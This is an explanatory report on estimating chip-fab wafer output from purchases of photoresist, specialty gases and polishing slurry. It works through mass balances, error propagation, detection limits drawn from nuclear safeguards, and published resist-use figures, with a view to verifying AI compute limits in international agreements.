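# Estimating semiconductor wafer output from purchases of photoresist, specialty gases and polishing slurry

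## What chip factories consume and why it might reveal their output

Chip factories, or fabs, build electronic circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers, then cut each wafer into separate chips. Nearly every stage uses up purchased materials, including photoresist (a light-sensitive liquid), process gases and polishing slurry. Each wafer uses some of these materials, so someone who knows what a fab bought and how much one wafer needs can in principle estimate how many wafers the fab processed. Inspectors have made similar inferences about hidden production in other industries.

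Much of the interest in estimating chip output from material purchases comes from people who want to limit, or at least track, the computing power available for AI. Every AI chip begins as part of a wafer. Counting wafers directly would be better, but it requires access to the fabs, and the ones that matter most may not grant it.

### One turn of the cycle

A fab builds a circuit layer by layer, repeating a short cycle. According to Hitachi High-Tech, an equipment maker, the fab deposits a thin film on the wafer, coats the film with photoresist, projects a circuit pattern onto the resist through a plate called a photomask, and develops the resist. It then etches the film through the openings in the resist. Some steps also require polishing, such as making the insulating trenches between neighbouring transistors, which come early in the process table in MKS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing*.

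The first step is deposition, in which a silicon-bearing gas and ammonia react in a closed chamber and leave a film of silicon nitride on the wafer. Some of the silicon and nitrogen ends up in that film, some forms a film on the chamber walls, and the rest leaves in the exhaust. In many deposition tools, operators clean the walls with a fluorine compound such as nitrogen trifluoride, which the fab buys in large quantities but does not deposit on wafers.

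Next, a coating tool spins the wafer and dispenses photoresist onto it. Each application of such a liquid to a wafer is called a coat. The spinning leaves a thin, even layer and flings most of the liquid over the edge into the drain. A lithography machine then exposes the resist to patterned light, using electricity and, in many machines, a little laser gas. Developer washes away part of the resist, leaving a stencil.

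Etching cuts the trenches. The tool turns a gas into plasma, which converts solid material into vapour wherever the stencil is open, and pumps remove the vapour. The choice of gas depends on the material being etched. Quirk and Serda's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology* shows carbon tetrafluoride for silicon dioxide, while silicon usually requires a chlorine or bromine compound. An oxygen plasma then strips off the stencil, after which the wafer carries nothing from the resist, the developer or the etch gas.

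A second deposition fills the trenches with silicon dioxide and unavoidably covers the surface around them. A machine then polishes off the excess by pressing the wafer against a rotating pad while slurry, a suspension of fine abrasive in water and chemicals, flows between them and carries the removed material away. Later steps remove the nitride. Essentially all that then remains on the wafer from the fab's purchases is the silicon dioxide in the trenches.

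Wafer output is harder to estimate from resist or slurry purchases than a car plant's output is from tyre purchases. Every car leaves the plant with a fixed number of tyres, whereas most of the resist and slurry ends up in a fab's drains and exhaust ducts. The amount used per wafer depends on the fab's recipe, which engineers can change.

The number of times the cycle repeats also varies by product. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) gives 10 to 24 photomasks as typical, and *Process Integration*, a set of course notes from Kiel University, gives more than 20 repetitions. Both describe older chips, and a leading-edge processor needs several times as many layers. Not every layer uses every material. For example, the MKS table describes how a fab forms wells, the regions of altered silicon in which transistors sit, by patterning resist and then firing ions through the openings. That layer consumes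 resist and developer but needs no film etching or polishing.

### Three families of purchases

Micron, the memory maker, divides a chip factory into ten areas in its introductory training slides. Photolithography, dry etch, chemical vapour deposition and chemical mechanical planarisation (the polishing step) use most of the photoresist, specialty gases and slurry. Others, such as metrology, mainly measure the wafer and consume little.

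Photolithography uses resists, primers that help the resist stick, anti-reflective coatings that go under or over it, thinners and developers. Consumption of these materials follows the number of mask layers (patterned layers of the chip), but only loosely, because one layer may need several exposures and several coats. Unlike most of the other materials, each resist is made for a particular wavelength of light, and only the more advanced process nodes (generations of manufacturing technology, with labels such as 28 nm or 7 nm) use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A purchase of EUV resist therefore gives some indication of what kind of wafer the buyer makes, which makes the resist a node-specific input.

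The second family is the gases used for etching, deposition and chamber cleaning. The amount used depends on how much film the fab deposits and etches away, so a thick film takes more gas than a thin one even though each counts as one layer. Cleaning gas use also depends on how often operators clean the chambers, which can be after every wafer or after many.

Polishing slurries and pads are the third group of consumables. Slurry flows throughout polishing, so the amount used depends on the number and length of polishing steps. Each pad polishes many wafers before it wears out, so pads give a coarser measure of wafer output than slurry does.

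Use of each material family depends on different features of the product, so purchases of one can partly check estimates based on another. If resist purchases double while slurry and gas purchases stay flat, output has probably not doubled. A new recipe, a different product or stockpiling is a more likely explanation.

### From purchases to wafers

The calculation uses a mass balance, which equates what entered a site with what the site used, stored, returned or lost. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes many nuclear controls as "accounting", meaning careful records of who creates nuclear material, where it goes and how people use and dispose of it. The paper suggests tracking chip fabrication and finished chips similarly. A mass balance on fab materials would start one step earlier, with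 what the fab consumes.

Suppose a fab buys 1,000 litres of one resist in a year, each coat takes 2 millilitres, and the fab's only product needs ten coats of it. The purchases cover 500,000 coats, or 50,000 wafers. If 200 of those litres were still in storage at the end of the year, the estimate drops to 40,000 wafers. If the product also needed twenty coats instead of ten, it drops to 20,000. The arithmetic is simple, and the next section gives the full equations. Nearly all the difficulty lies in finding the quantities, which a buyer has no reason to publish.

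An analyst also has to decide where the site ends. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes two fabs owned by the Chinese contract chipmaker SMIC that are connected by a bridge with an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. US export rules treat the buildings as separate, and only one is under sanctions, but they operate as a single fab. Photoresist delivered to the unsanctioned building could be used on wafers that spend half their time in the other building, so a materials balance for either building alone would be misleading.

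Purchases of blank silicon wafers are useful evidence of output, since each finished wafer began as a blank. But fabs also buy blanks for testing equipment, some wafers fail partway through, and a delivery of blanks reveals little about what the fab will build on them. Purchases of consumables provide information about the layers, which differ between an advanced processor and a cheap controller.

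### Why anyone would want the count

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which an executive council could limit the total number of AI chips made each year. Such a cap would have little effect unless somebody could tell how many chips the fabs had made.

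A census of existing chips needs a production figure too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owning company. The other 4.5 million is found by subtraction, so a 10% error in the total would change it by about 2 million. Smuggled chips widen this gap because sales records don't show where they end up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit of computing power based on Nvidia's H100 AI chip) into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Most smuggled chips are made outside China, so a wafer count for Chinese fabs would miss them, but a count covering every advanced fab would include them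 in the total.

Wafer counts estimated from purchases are too coarse to detect small numbers of chips. A large AI processor covers roughly 800 square millimetres, so a wafer 300 millimetres across holds several dozen. Scher and colleagues want monitoring for any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, but that many chips take up only a fraction of one wafer, which purchase records will never reveal. National programmes are a more promising target. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei has run tens of thousands of wafers at SMIC for the main processor of its Ascend 910B AI chip. Even this is small next to a big fab's total output. If a fab processed an illustrative 50,000 wafers a month, a 10% error over a year would come to 60,000 wafers, perhaps more than the whole AI programme.

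The estimate also stops at wafers. How many working chips each one yields is a separate problem, with its own uncertainties.

### Materials in the verification proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six proposals include tracking chip production, three include inspecting fabs and two include capping output. The paper's tables have no category for raw materials, but they merge similar measures, and at least one of the proposals does mention materials.

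*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes tracking "raw materials and component parts" in its table of mechanisms. Intelligence agencies and an international body would follow the supply chain from raw materials to EUV machines and clean-room parts. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as medium, with one to three years to set up. "Medium" means that some new technology is necessary but that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply it in a year. They doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking, and they leave the details to future work. They rate two related measures as highly feasible within a year: financial intelligence on purchases of AI-relevant raw materials, and fab inspections that include inventory audits. So they seem to think that the records can be obtained but that interpreting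 them is still an open problem. They have low confidence in most of these ratings, all of which assume strong political will.

The doubt about specificity is reasonable, because the resists, gases and slurries used to make an AI processor are also used to make a phone processor on the same production line. A node-specific input can distinguish advanced wafers from older kinds, but it cannot by itself distinguish two products made at the same node.

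*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article VI calls for monitoring of AI chip factories and "key inputs to chip production", starting at fabrication, and would require AI chip production to halt where monitoring is not feasible. The draft defines manufacturing equipment, including lithography, deposition and etch tools, but none of its definitions covers materials. The only key input named in the notes on the article, published on the book's website, is the EUV lithography machine. According to those notes, inspectors can easily tell AI chips from phone chips by their memory and specialised circuits. An analyst who has only a resist invoice cannot make that distinction.

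Chipmaking machines are easier to monitor than chemicals, but they show only how much a fab could produce. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes a supply network of hundreds of firms across dozens of countries. Lithography is its most concentrated point, since the Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine, and one seller of very large machines is far easier to watch than many sellers of chemicals. Machines also last, and the treaty would regulate equipment more tightly than chips because equipment can produce chips for many years. But a machine may run all year or stand idle, and an outside observer can tell which only from something the fab uses up.

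Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) contains the closest earlier statement of the idea. Baker considers how a state might make AI chips in secret by under-reporting output at a declared fab, hiding extra machines there, or building a secret fab. He would monitor the declared fab's procurement for undeclared purchases of manufacturing materials to detect the first two, and monitor suppliers' sales to detect a secret fab. He presents this to show that verification could work, not as a policy suggestion. His approach can work with less detailed data than an estimate of quantity needs, because it looks for purchases that should not exist, and one unexplained shipment could be enough to prompt an inspection.

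Koopmanschap and Barten think covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex. If they are right, under-reporting at known fabs is the more pressing worry. For those fabs, Baker's list also includes measuring devices on the machines and continuous monitoring of everything that leaves the site, both of which would work better than estimating output from invoices. Purchase records are most useful when inspectors are absent, or as a second check on what the fab declares. Even then, a determined state could falsify them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, class financial audits as a supplementary check largely because documents can be forged, though forgery is harder when employees might reveal it.

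None of these proposals uses a fab's or country's purchase records to calculate how many wafers it made, of what kind, and with how large an error.

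## Calculating wafers from purchases and how the errors add up

The full calculation has two steps, finding a fab's consumption and then dividing it by the amount used per wafer. The quantities in the worked examples are illustrative unless a named source supplies them.

### Consumption first, then wafers

Some American fabs already do the first step every year, because several etching and cleaning gases are greenhouse gases and the fabs have to report their emissions. EPA's *Technical Support Document for Process Emissions from Electronics Manufacture* (2010), which the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote for the reporting rule, gives this balance for one gas over one year:

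consumption = opening stock − closing stock + acquisitions − disbursements

Acquisitions are purchases and anything else that arrives. Disbursements are mostly heels, the gas left in a cylinder when the fab takes it out of service and returns it to the supplier. Suppose a fab buys 60,000 kg of a gas, sends back 6,000 kg as heels, and ends the year with 3,000 kg more in stock than it started with. It used 51,000 kg. The second step is a division:

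wafers = consumption ÷ use per wafer

At 0.10 kg per wafer, 51,000 kg is enough for 510,000 wafers.

The estimate is sensitive to assumptions about the heel, the gas left in a cylinder when the fab returns it. An analyst who ignored heels would get 570,000 wafers, about 12% too many. EPA considered a standard heel of 10% of the cylinder, taken from international guidelines, but concluded that it could misstate consumption because heels vary with the gas, the cylinder and the fab's practices. If this fab returned only 5%, it used 54,000 kg and the estimate rises to 540,000 wafers.

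The figure for gas used per finished wafer has to cover all the gas the fab uses, including gas for test wafers and wafers that fail partway. An analyst who knows only the recipe will leave this gas out. If the recipe calls for 0.09 kg per wafer and tests and failures add 0.01 kg, dividing purchases by the recipe figure gives about 567,000 wafers instead of 510,000.

In practice, gas use per wafer is the least certain number in the calculation. If it could be 20% higher or lower than 0.10 kg, output could be anywhere from 425,000 to 637,500 wafers. The range is uneven because the calculation divides by use per wafer, so a fab that uses 20% less gas per wafer can make 25% more wafers from the same amount of gas.

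Inside a fab, the relationship between gas use and wafers can be much tighter. EPA lets fabs divide their gas between processes using a model based on wafer passes, where one pass is one wafer going once through a process step on one tool. The fab checks the model by comparing modelled and actual gas use over at least 30 days, and for the etching gas it uses most, the two may differ by no more than 5%. An outsider with only invoices doesn't know the number of wafer passes or each tool's gas flow and running time, so would do very well to get within 5% using one gas.

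### Several products at once

Most fabs make more than one kind of wafer, and so does any country with a sizeable chip industry. Each input then supplies one equation. For two products it reads:

consumption of the input = (use per mature wafer × mature wafers) + (use per advanced wafer × advanced wafers)

With many inputs and products, the equations can be written together as **c** = **Uw**, where **c** lists the consumption of each input, **w** lists the unknown wafer counts, and **U** is a table of how much of each input each product uses per wafer. The analyst solves for **w**, which has a single answer only if there are at least as many independent equations as products.

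The word "independent" matters here. Let a mature wafer take 30 coats of resist and 12 polishes, and an advanced wafer 80 coats and 32 polishes. An analyst works out from purchases that a country used 11 million coats and 4.4 million polishes. That makes two equations for two unknowns, which looks like enough. But all of these fit:

| Mature wafers | Advanced wafers | Coats | Polishes |
|---|---|---|---|
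| about 367,000 | 0 | 11 million | 4.4 million |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 11 million | 4.4 million |
| 0 | 137,500 | 11 million | 4.4 million |

An advanced wafer uses 2⅔ times as many coats as a mature one and also 2⅔ times as many polishes. Because the two ratios are equal, the polishing equation is just the coating equation multiplied by 0.4, and it adds no information about the mix of advanced and mature wafers. A third input with the same ratio wouldn't help either.

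Real inputs are unlikely to be so exactly proportional, but nearly proportional inputs cause almost as much trouble. If the advanced wafer takes 34 polishes instead of 32, the equations have a unique solution, and 11 million coats and 4.6 million polishes give exactly 100,000 wafers of each kind. But if the analyst's figure for polishes is 1% too high, the solution becomes 123,000 advanced wafers and about 39,000 mature ones, which looks reasonable. If the figure is 5% too high, the equations give a negative number of mature wafers, which at least warns the analyst that something is wrong.

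A node-specific input such as EUV resist removes the ambiguity. Suppose 15 of the advanced wafer's 80 coats are EUV resist and the mature wafer uses none. If purchases cover 1.5 million EUV coats, the country made 100,000 advanced wafers. Those account for 8 million of the 11 million coats, and the other 3 million are enough for 100,000 mature wafers. EUV resist purchases indicate advanced production, but a lack of them does not rule it out, because chipmakers have also made 7 nm chips without EUV machines.

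### Bounds when there is no single answer

When the equations have many solutions, the analyst can still use linear programming to find the smallest and largest numbers of advanced wafers consistent with the records. This method finds the minimum or maximum of a quantity subject to linear constraints, which here are the consumption equations and the requirement that no wafer count be negative. With 11 million coats and 4.4 million polishes, advanced output is between 0 and 137,500 wafers.

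That range is useless, but other evidence can narrow it. If the country bought only 250,000 blank silicon wafers and had none in stock, it cannot have finished more than 250,000 wafers of all kinds. At least 70,000 of those must have been advanced to use up 11 million coats. If its machines could process at most 120,000 advanced wafers, the range is 70,000 to 120,000. This upper limit depends on the fabs' manufacturing capacity, and the inspections that Scher and Thiergart describe would check whether fabs have the capacity they claim.

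If the coat and polish figures are accurate only to within 5%, the analyst can replace each equation with a pair of inequalities, which lowers the minimum from 70,000 advanced wafers to 59,000. The true number lies within the calculated range as long as the inputs lie within their stated limits. The method gives no probabilities, but for an accusation such a range may be more useful than a best guess.

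### How the errors combine

From here on, an error of 20% means a standard deviation of 20%, not a hard limit like those in a linear programme. If the errors are normally distributed, the truth lies within 20% of the estimate about two-thirds of the time. When one quantity is divided by another and their errors are small and unrelated, the relative error of the result is roughly the square root of the sum of the squares of the two relative errors. If an analyst knows consumption to within 5% and use per wafer to within 20%, the wafer count has an error of about 20.6%. Perfect purchase records would reduce that only to 20%, so effort spent on getting better invoices is mostly wasted while use per wafer stays this uncertain.

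Combining inputs is more promising. Suppose the analyst makes separate estimates from resist, an etching gas, a cleaning gas and slurry, each with a 20% error, and averages them. If the errors are independent, the average has an error of 20% divided by the square root of four, or 10%. The general formula for *n* estimates with the same error σ and a correlation of ρ between each pair is:

combined error = σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n]

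With a correlation of 0.5, the four estimates have a combined error of about 16%. Sixteen inputs would reduce it only to 14.6%, and no number of inputs could reduce it below 14.1%.

Some correlation between errors is hard to avoid, because one wrong assumption can skew the estimates from every material. If the analyst thinks a chip has 60 mask layers and it has 75, the assumed use of resist, etching gas and slurry per wafer will probably all be too low. A fab that stockpiles ahead of expected sanctions may also buy extra of everything. The best cross-checks therefore come from inputs whose errors have different causes, and a fifth material estimated from the same chip teardown adds little.

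Nuclear accountants distinguish between random and systematic error. The *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman 2024), the manual for a Sandia National Laboratories toolkit for nuclear material accounts, models each measurement as the true value multiplied by (1 + r + s). The random error r changes with every measurement, while the systematic error s stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument. Averaging twelve months of measurements reduces a random error of 20% a month to about 6%, but leaves a systematic error of 20% unchanged. An incorrect figure for the amount of material used per wafer is a systematic error, so collecting more invoices won't correct it.

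Systematic errors can partly cancel. In Shoman's derivation, a biased scale that weighs both opening and closing stock does less harm than two unrelated errors of the same size. For example, if a fab starts the year with 10,000 kg of gas and ends it with 13,000 kg, a scale that reads 2% high overstates the closing stock by 260 kg but the change in stock by only 60 kg. An error in the assumed use per wafer also cancels when an analyst compares one year with the next. If the recipes and products stay the same, a 10% rise in consumption means about 10% more wafers, however wrong the assumed use per wafer is. Purchase records therefore show growth in output more reliably than total output.

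### Looking for a hidden production line

Suppose a country's declared fabs use 45 million coats of resist a month, and a hidden line at another site makes 10,000 advanced wafers a month at 80 coats each. The hidden line uses 800,000 coats a month, which adds 1.8% to the national total.

An estimate with a 10% error can hardly detect the hidden line. If the analyst sets an alarm that a country with no hidden line would trip 5% of the time, the country with the hidden line would trip it about 7% of the time.

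How much hidden production would the analyst catch? Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, discusses a formula that nuclear inspectors once used for the smallest loss their accounts could be expected to reveal:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput

Throughput is the amount of material a plant handles between two stocktakes. The 3.29 is 1.645 twice over. Setting the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above zero keeps false alarms to 5%, and a real loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm to trip it 95% of the time. Applied to 45 million coats a month, the formula gives:

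| Error in the estimate | Smallest hidden line detectable (advanced wafers a month) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 370,000 |
| 10% | 185,000 |
| 5% | 93,000 |
| 1% | 19,000 |
| 0.5% | 9,300 |

Detecting the 10,000-wafer line requires an error of no more than about 0.54%. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, expects an error of 0.2% when a uranium enrichment plant closes its accounts, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication, 1% for plutonium reprocessing, 4% for separate scrap stores and 25% for waste stores. An estimate based on resist purchases would need to be roughly as accurate as the accounts of a plutonium fuel plant, but its error would probably be closer to that of a waste store.

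The same hidden line is much easier to detect from purchases of a node-specific input, because there is much less legitimate consumption to hide it in. If the same country openly makes 40,000 advanced wafers a month, the hidden line adds 25% to its use of any material that only advanced wafers need. With a 10% error and the same 5% false-alarm rate, the analyst would catch it about 80% of the time.

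Comparing months might also help if the line opens during the period being monitored, because a constant error in use per wafer cancels out. But the analyst would have to detect a 1.8% step in a series that also changes with ordinary demand, new products and inventory levels.

### What nuclear inspectors do with a gap

The IAEA's balance equation looks much like the one for a fab. Material unaccounted for is opening stock plus increases minus decreases, minus whatever the stocktake finds at the end. The difference is in what the result should be. A fuel plant does not use up its uranium, so the balance should close at zero apart from measurement error, and staff can weigh or assay each term. A chip fab is meant to use up its gas. Its unaccounted-for material appears only after another subtraction:

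unaccounted-for material = consumption − (declared wafers × use per wafer)

This step relies on gas use per wafer, the least certain number in the calculation. Suppose the fab that used 51,000 kg of gas declares 400,000 wafers. At 0.10 kg each, those wafers would account for 40,000 kg, leaving 11,000 kg unexplained, enough for another 110,000 wafers. If use per wafer has a 20% error and consumption a 2% error, the uncertainty in the gap is about 8,100 kg, which puts the gap 1.4 standard deviations from zero. The IAEA traditionally sets its threshold at two or three, depending on how many false alarms it will accept, so this gap would be attributed to measurement error even though more than a fifth of the fab's output may be missing from its declaration. If use per wafer were known to 5%, the same gap would be almost five standard deviations from zero and very hard to attribute to error.

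If inspectors tested a hundred honest fabs every month at a 5% false-alarm rate, they would have about 60 false alarms a year to investigate. At a 1% rate, which the IAEA gives as a typical choice, they would have about 12, but they would also miss more real cases.

A large uncertainty also makes it easier to hide production. In what the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), the operator takes some material, does not falsify the records, and counts on the gap looking like measurement error. Operators can also shrink the gap with entries that are hard to check, such as measured discards. A fab would have many such entries available. It could overstate its test wafers, rework or chamber cleaning, which would raise the apparent legitimate use of materials per wafer and hide undeclared wafers.

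Drawing up accounts more often or for smaller areas does not improve the chance of detecting slow, steady losses. Shoman summarises results by Avenhaus and Jaech showing that, for a fixed false-alarm rate and an unknown pattern of loss, the best test is a single balance over the whole period. Using smaller areas does help to locate a loss, and the result does not cover losses that happen all at once. A hidden line running all year would cause a slow, steady loss, so an annual national balance should detect it about as well as monthly balances for each fab would, assuming the data are equally good.

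Even very accurate measurements may not show whether material is missing from a large plant. In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT applied the formula for the smallest detectable loss to the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. With a 1% error, Lyman reports, annual accounts could reliably reveal only losses above 246 kg of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so more than 30 bombs' worth could in principle go missing unnoticed. The agency seems to have since dropped the formula as a standard, which Lyman suggests may have served to hide how poorly the accounts performed.

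Real gaps have taken years to explain. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, the unexplained amount of plutonium reached about 69 kg by 1994. Much of it was powder stuck inside the equipment, and staff could measure that powder only to within about 15%. The operator resisted opening the equipment until the gap became public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement. In late 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg remained unexplained. At the nearby reprocessing plant, Japan reported in 2003 that measured plutonium was 206 kg short of the amount estimated to have arrived, a gap equal to nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had handled. A few months later it attributed 147 kg of this to waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could have known those figures so precisely.

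These plants were declared, had inspectors inside, and handled a material that every government takes seriously. Photoresist is cheap, a gap in its accounts would have many more innocent explanations, and few people would spend $100 million to find the cause.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recounts how an inspection system designed around declared nuclear sites repeatedly failed to find secret ones, and investigations usually began with tips from national intelligence agencies. National purchase totals have a small advantage in detecting undeclared fabs, because they include whatever a secret fab buys through ordinary channels. But as the hidden-line example shows, this helps little when the total is large and the error is 10%.

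### How accurate would the count need to be?

That depends heavily on the agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It rates an H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second. At an assumed 40% of that speed, a thousand H100s would reach the limit in about a month. If each wafer yields an illustrative 40 working processors, a thousand chips require 25 wafers, or 0.005% of annual output at a fab that makes 510,000 wafers a year. That is far too little to detect from purchase records, as are the chips for the draft's 16-chip clusters.

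The draft's categories are also hard to match to purchase records. Scher and colleagues define advanced chips as those made at 28 nm or finer and treat AI chips as a subset with no sharp boundary. Purchases of EUV resist would identify only part of the advanced category, since fabs make 28 nm wafers without it.

Agreements about national totals need less precision. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that the US and China could each destroy a fraction of their AI chips once AI reaches some level of capability. This would be easier to check than rules about how the chips are used, but each side would need a fairly good idea of how many chips the other had. Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies could probably estimate a rival's stock to within about 5%, which he considers enough for a minimal version of the deal. His estimate is for finished chips and assumes an agency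 can use every source it has, so it doesn't apply to estimates based only on resist or gas purchases.

Published estimates give reason to doubt the 5% figure. SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differ by 50% on Huawei's 2025 chip production, though agencies may have better information than either. Larger cuts also require more accurate counts. Suppose that for every 100 chips one side has, the other counts only 95. If the deal is to destroy 10% of the counted chips, the cheating side keeps 90.5 instead of 90, which hardly matters. If the deal is to destroy 90%, it keeps 14.5 instead of 10, or 45% more than intended.

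An independent purchase-based estimate with a 16% error would do little to improve a figure already accurate to 5%. Combining the two with the best possible weighting reduces the error only to about 4.8%. The purchase-based estimate would be useful mainly as a check. If the intelligence estimate implied half as many wafers as the country's purchases could account for, analysts would have to explain the difference.

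Greenblatt is optimistic partly because he doesn't expect countries to hide their chips actively until fairly late, so ordinary records will exist for most of the stock. Estimates from purchase records depend on that assumption even more than chip counts do. Purchase records are useful because suppliers and fabs keep them for their own business reasons, but a government that expected a treaty could start buying through intermediaries years before it signed one.

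## Measured use of photoresist and polishing slurry per wafer

A fab's use of resist or slurry per wafer is the number of times it applies the material to a wafer multiplied by the amount it applies each time. Engineers have measured both, usually to cut spending. They have more reason to publish a reduction than an ordinary recipe, so published figures tend to show how little a fab could use rather than how much a typical fab uses.

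### How much resist one coat takes

*VOC Emissions Reduction from Photolithographic Processes* (Peterson, 1999) describes how fabs coated 200 mm wafers at the time. In less than two seconds, a nozzle dispenses 3 to 5 ml of resist onto a wafer turning at about 2,000 revolutions a minute. The wafer then spins at about 3,000 revolutions a minute for another 20 to 30 seconds. Resist flows off the edge and its solvent evaporates until the remaining film is too stiff to flow. Of 5 ml dispensed, about 0.06 ml stays on the wafer.

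Fabs use this much resist because it has to cover the whole wafer evenly. Surface tension hinders the liquid from spreading, and a bare patch would ruin the chips there. Fabs can't reuse the runoff on a second wafer because evaporation and contamination have changed its precise composition.

The volume dispensed has almost no effect on the finished film. In Peterson's measurements the thickness closely followed a formula with no term for volume:

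film thickness ∝ viscosity^0.4 ÷ (spin speed)^0.52

Peterson also tried dispensing the resist in two stages. One millilitre at 6,000 revolutions a minute wetted the surface, and another at 2,000 built up the film. This used 2 ml instead of 5 and gave the same thickness and uniformity as before. Such variation makes it harder to estimate output from resist purchases, because an analyst can take a chip apart and count many of its layers but can't tell from it how much resist the fab dispensed.

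Later experiments used less resist per coat. A small dose from a wide nozzle tends to break up instead of flowing in a continuous stream, so Li, Lehmann and Greene (2005), in *Evaluation of photo resist coating performance of small dispense nozzle size*, tried six narrow nozzles, from 0.5 to 1.0 mm across. They tested six resists with viscosities from 2 to 30 centipoise (water is about 1). Resists below 10 centipoise gave acceptable films with 0.4 to 0.5 ml per coat, and more viscous ones needed 0.9 to 1.0 ml.

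In *Stability of photo resist coating performance of small dispense nozzle size*, the same team (Li, Lehmann and Greene, 2006) tested whether the small doses stayed reliable in a working fab. Over 15 days, they applied doses of 0.4 and 0.5 ml to batches of 25 wafers and to single wafers, and looked for defects on four kinds of layer. The normal process used 0.6 to 0.75 ml, so the new nozzles saved between 17% and 47%, a much smaller change than the fall from 5 ml. An analyst who applied Peterson's 5 ml to that normal process would have undercounted its wafers by a factor of about seven or eight.

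A fab can also use less resist by first wetting the wafer with a cheap solvent. The patent *Solvent prewet and method to dispense the solvent prewet* describes wetting a 200 mm wafer with 0.3 to 1.0 ml of solvent, after which 0.5 ml of resist is enough. How well this works depends on how the two liquids interact. In *The correlation between ArF resist dispense volume and surface tension*, Kuo (2013) studied this on 300 mm wafers, the size advanced fabs use, with several resists and two pre-wetting methods.

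Some resist never reaches a wafer. Flushing the air out of a new filter can take litres of resist, and at 0.5 ml a coat, two litres is enough for 4,000 coats. Very small doses also make a failed coat more likely, and the fab then has to strip the wafer and coat it again. Dispense experiments don't measure either loss.

### Samsung's thick resist

Thick resists take much more liquid. Samsung uses one to make 3D NAND, a type of flash memory that stacks its cells in many layers. The edge of the stack must form a staircase so that wires can reach each layer. The fab coats the wafer once with thick resist, etches one step, shrinks the resist sideways, etches the next step, and repeats this until the resist is too thin to use.

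The Korean outlet The Elec, citing industry sources, reported that Samsung cut its photoresist use in 3D NAND production from 7–8 ml to 4–4.5 ml per coat, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Cuts Photoresist Usage in 3D NAND Production, Boosting Cost Efficiency* (2024). Samsung did so by controlling the spin speed and adjusting the etching that follows.

At the midpoints of the two ranges, 7.5 and 4.25 ml, Samsung's purchases of this resist would fall by 43% if it kept making the same number of wafers. An analyst still dividing by 7.5 ml would report a 43% fall in output. This false fall could be anywhere from 36% to 50%, depending on where in the two ranges the true figures lie. The same mistake could also hide growth, because resist purchases would have stayed flat if Samsung had raised output by 76% while making the change.

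An outsider would have had little warning, because the change was not visible in the product and became public only when people in the industry talked to a reporter. Steady slurry purchases would have been the main sign that output had not fallen.

### How many coats a wafer takes

Exposure counts are easier to find than dispense volumes. Jones (2018), who runs the cost-modelling firm IC Knowledge, put the mask count for 7 nm logic chips at around 85 and expected more than 100 at 5 nm. He was arguing for EUV, so the 5 nm figure seems to assume production without it. SemiAnalysis' *Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, JSR Battle It Out* gives more than 70 lithography passes for a leading-edge wafer, with over 20 using EUV at N3, TSMC's 3 nm process.

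These figures are reasonably consistent. Jones estimates that one EUV exposure replaces three or more optical ones. Replacing 20 EUV passes with 60 optical passes would raise the total from 70 to 110, close to his forecast. Because EUV needs fewer exposures, the number of coats does not rise steadily from node to node. A 3 nm wafer made with EUV may need fewer coats than a 7 nm wafer made without it, so an analyst who extended the trend from older nodes would overestimate the coats needed.

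ASML (2024) estimates an average of 19 to 21 EUV exposures per advanced logic wafer in 2025 and 25 to 30 in 2030. For DRAM, the main working memory in computers, it estimates 5 in 2025 and 7 to 10 in 2030. In the 2030 figures, ASML counts each exposure on its newer high-NA machines, which print finer features, as two ordinary ones. It expects 4 to 6 high-NA exposures per logic wafer. Each needs only one coat of resist, so a logic wafer could need about 19 to 26 EUV resist coats in 2030, not many more than in 2025.

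NAND makers do not need EUV. Jones describes deposition and etching, not lithography, as the main drivers of 3D NAND, and SemiAnalysis puts lithography at 10% to 12% of the cost, a smaller share than for logic or DRAM. Holland and Scott (2024), in *Advanced Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps and Implications to CMP Materials*, list NAND chips with 232 layers and expect more than 400 by 2027, but these are layers of memory cells, not mask layers.

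NAND can still use a lot of resist. If, for illustration, one thick coat makes eight steps of the staircase, 232 layers need 29 coats. At 4.25 ml per coat, the staircase alone takes about 123 ml per wafer, compared with 35 ml for a logic wafer with 70 coats of 0.5 ml. The volume of resist a country buys could therefore depend more on how much flash memory it makes than on how many processors it makes, even though processors need far more lithography.

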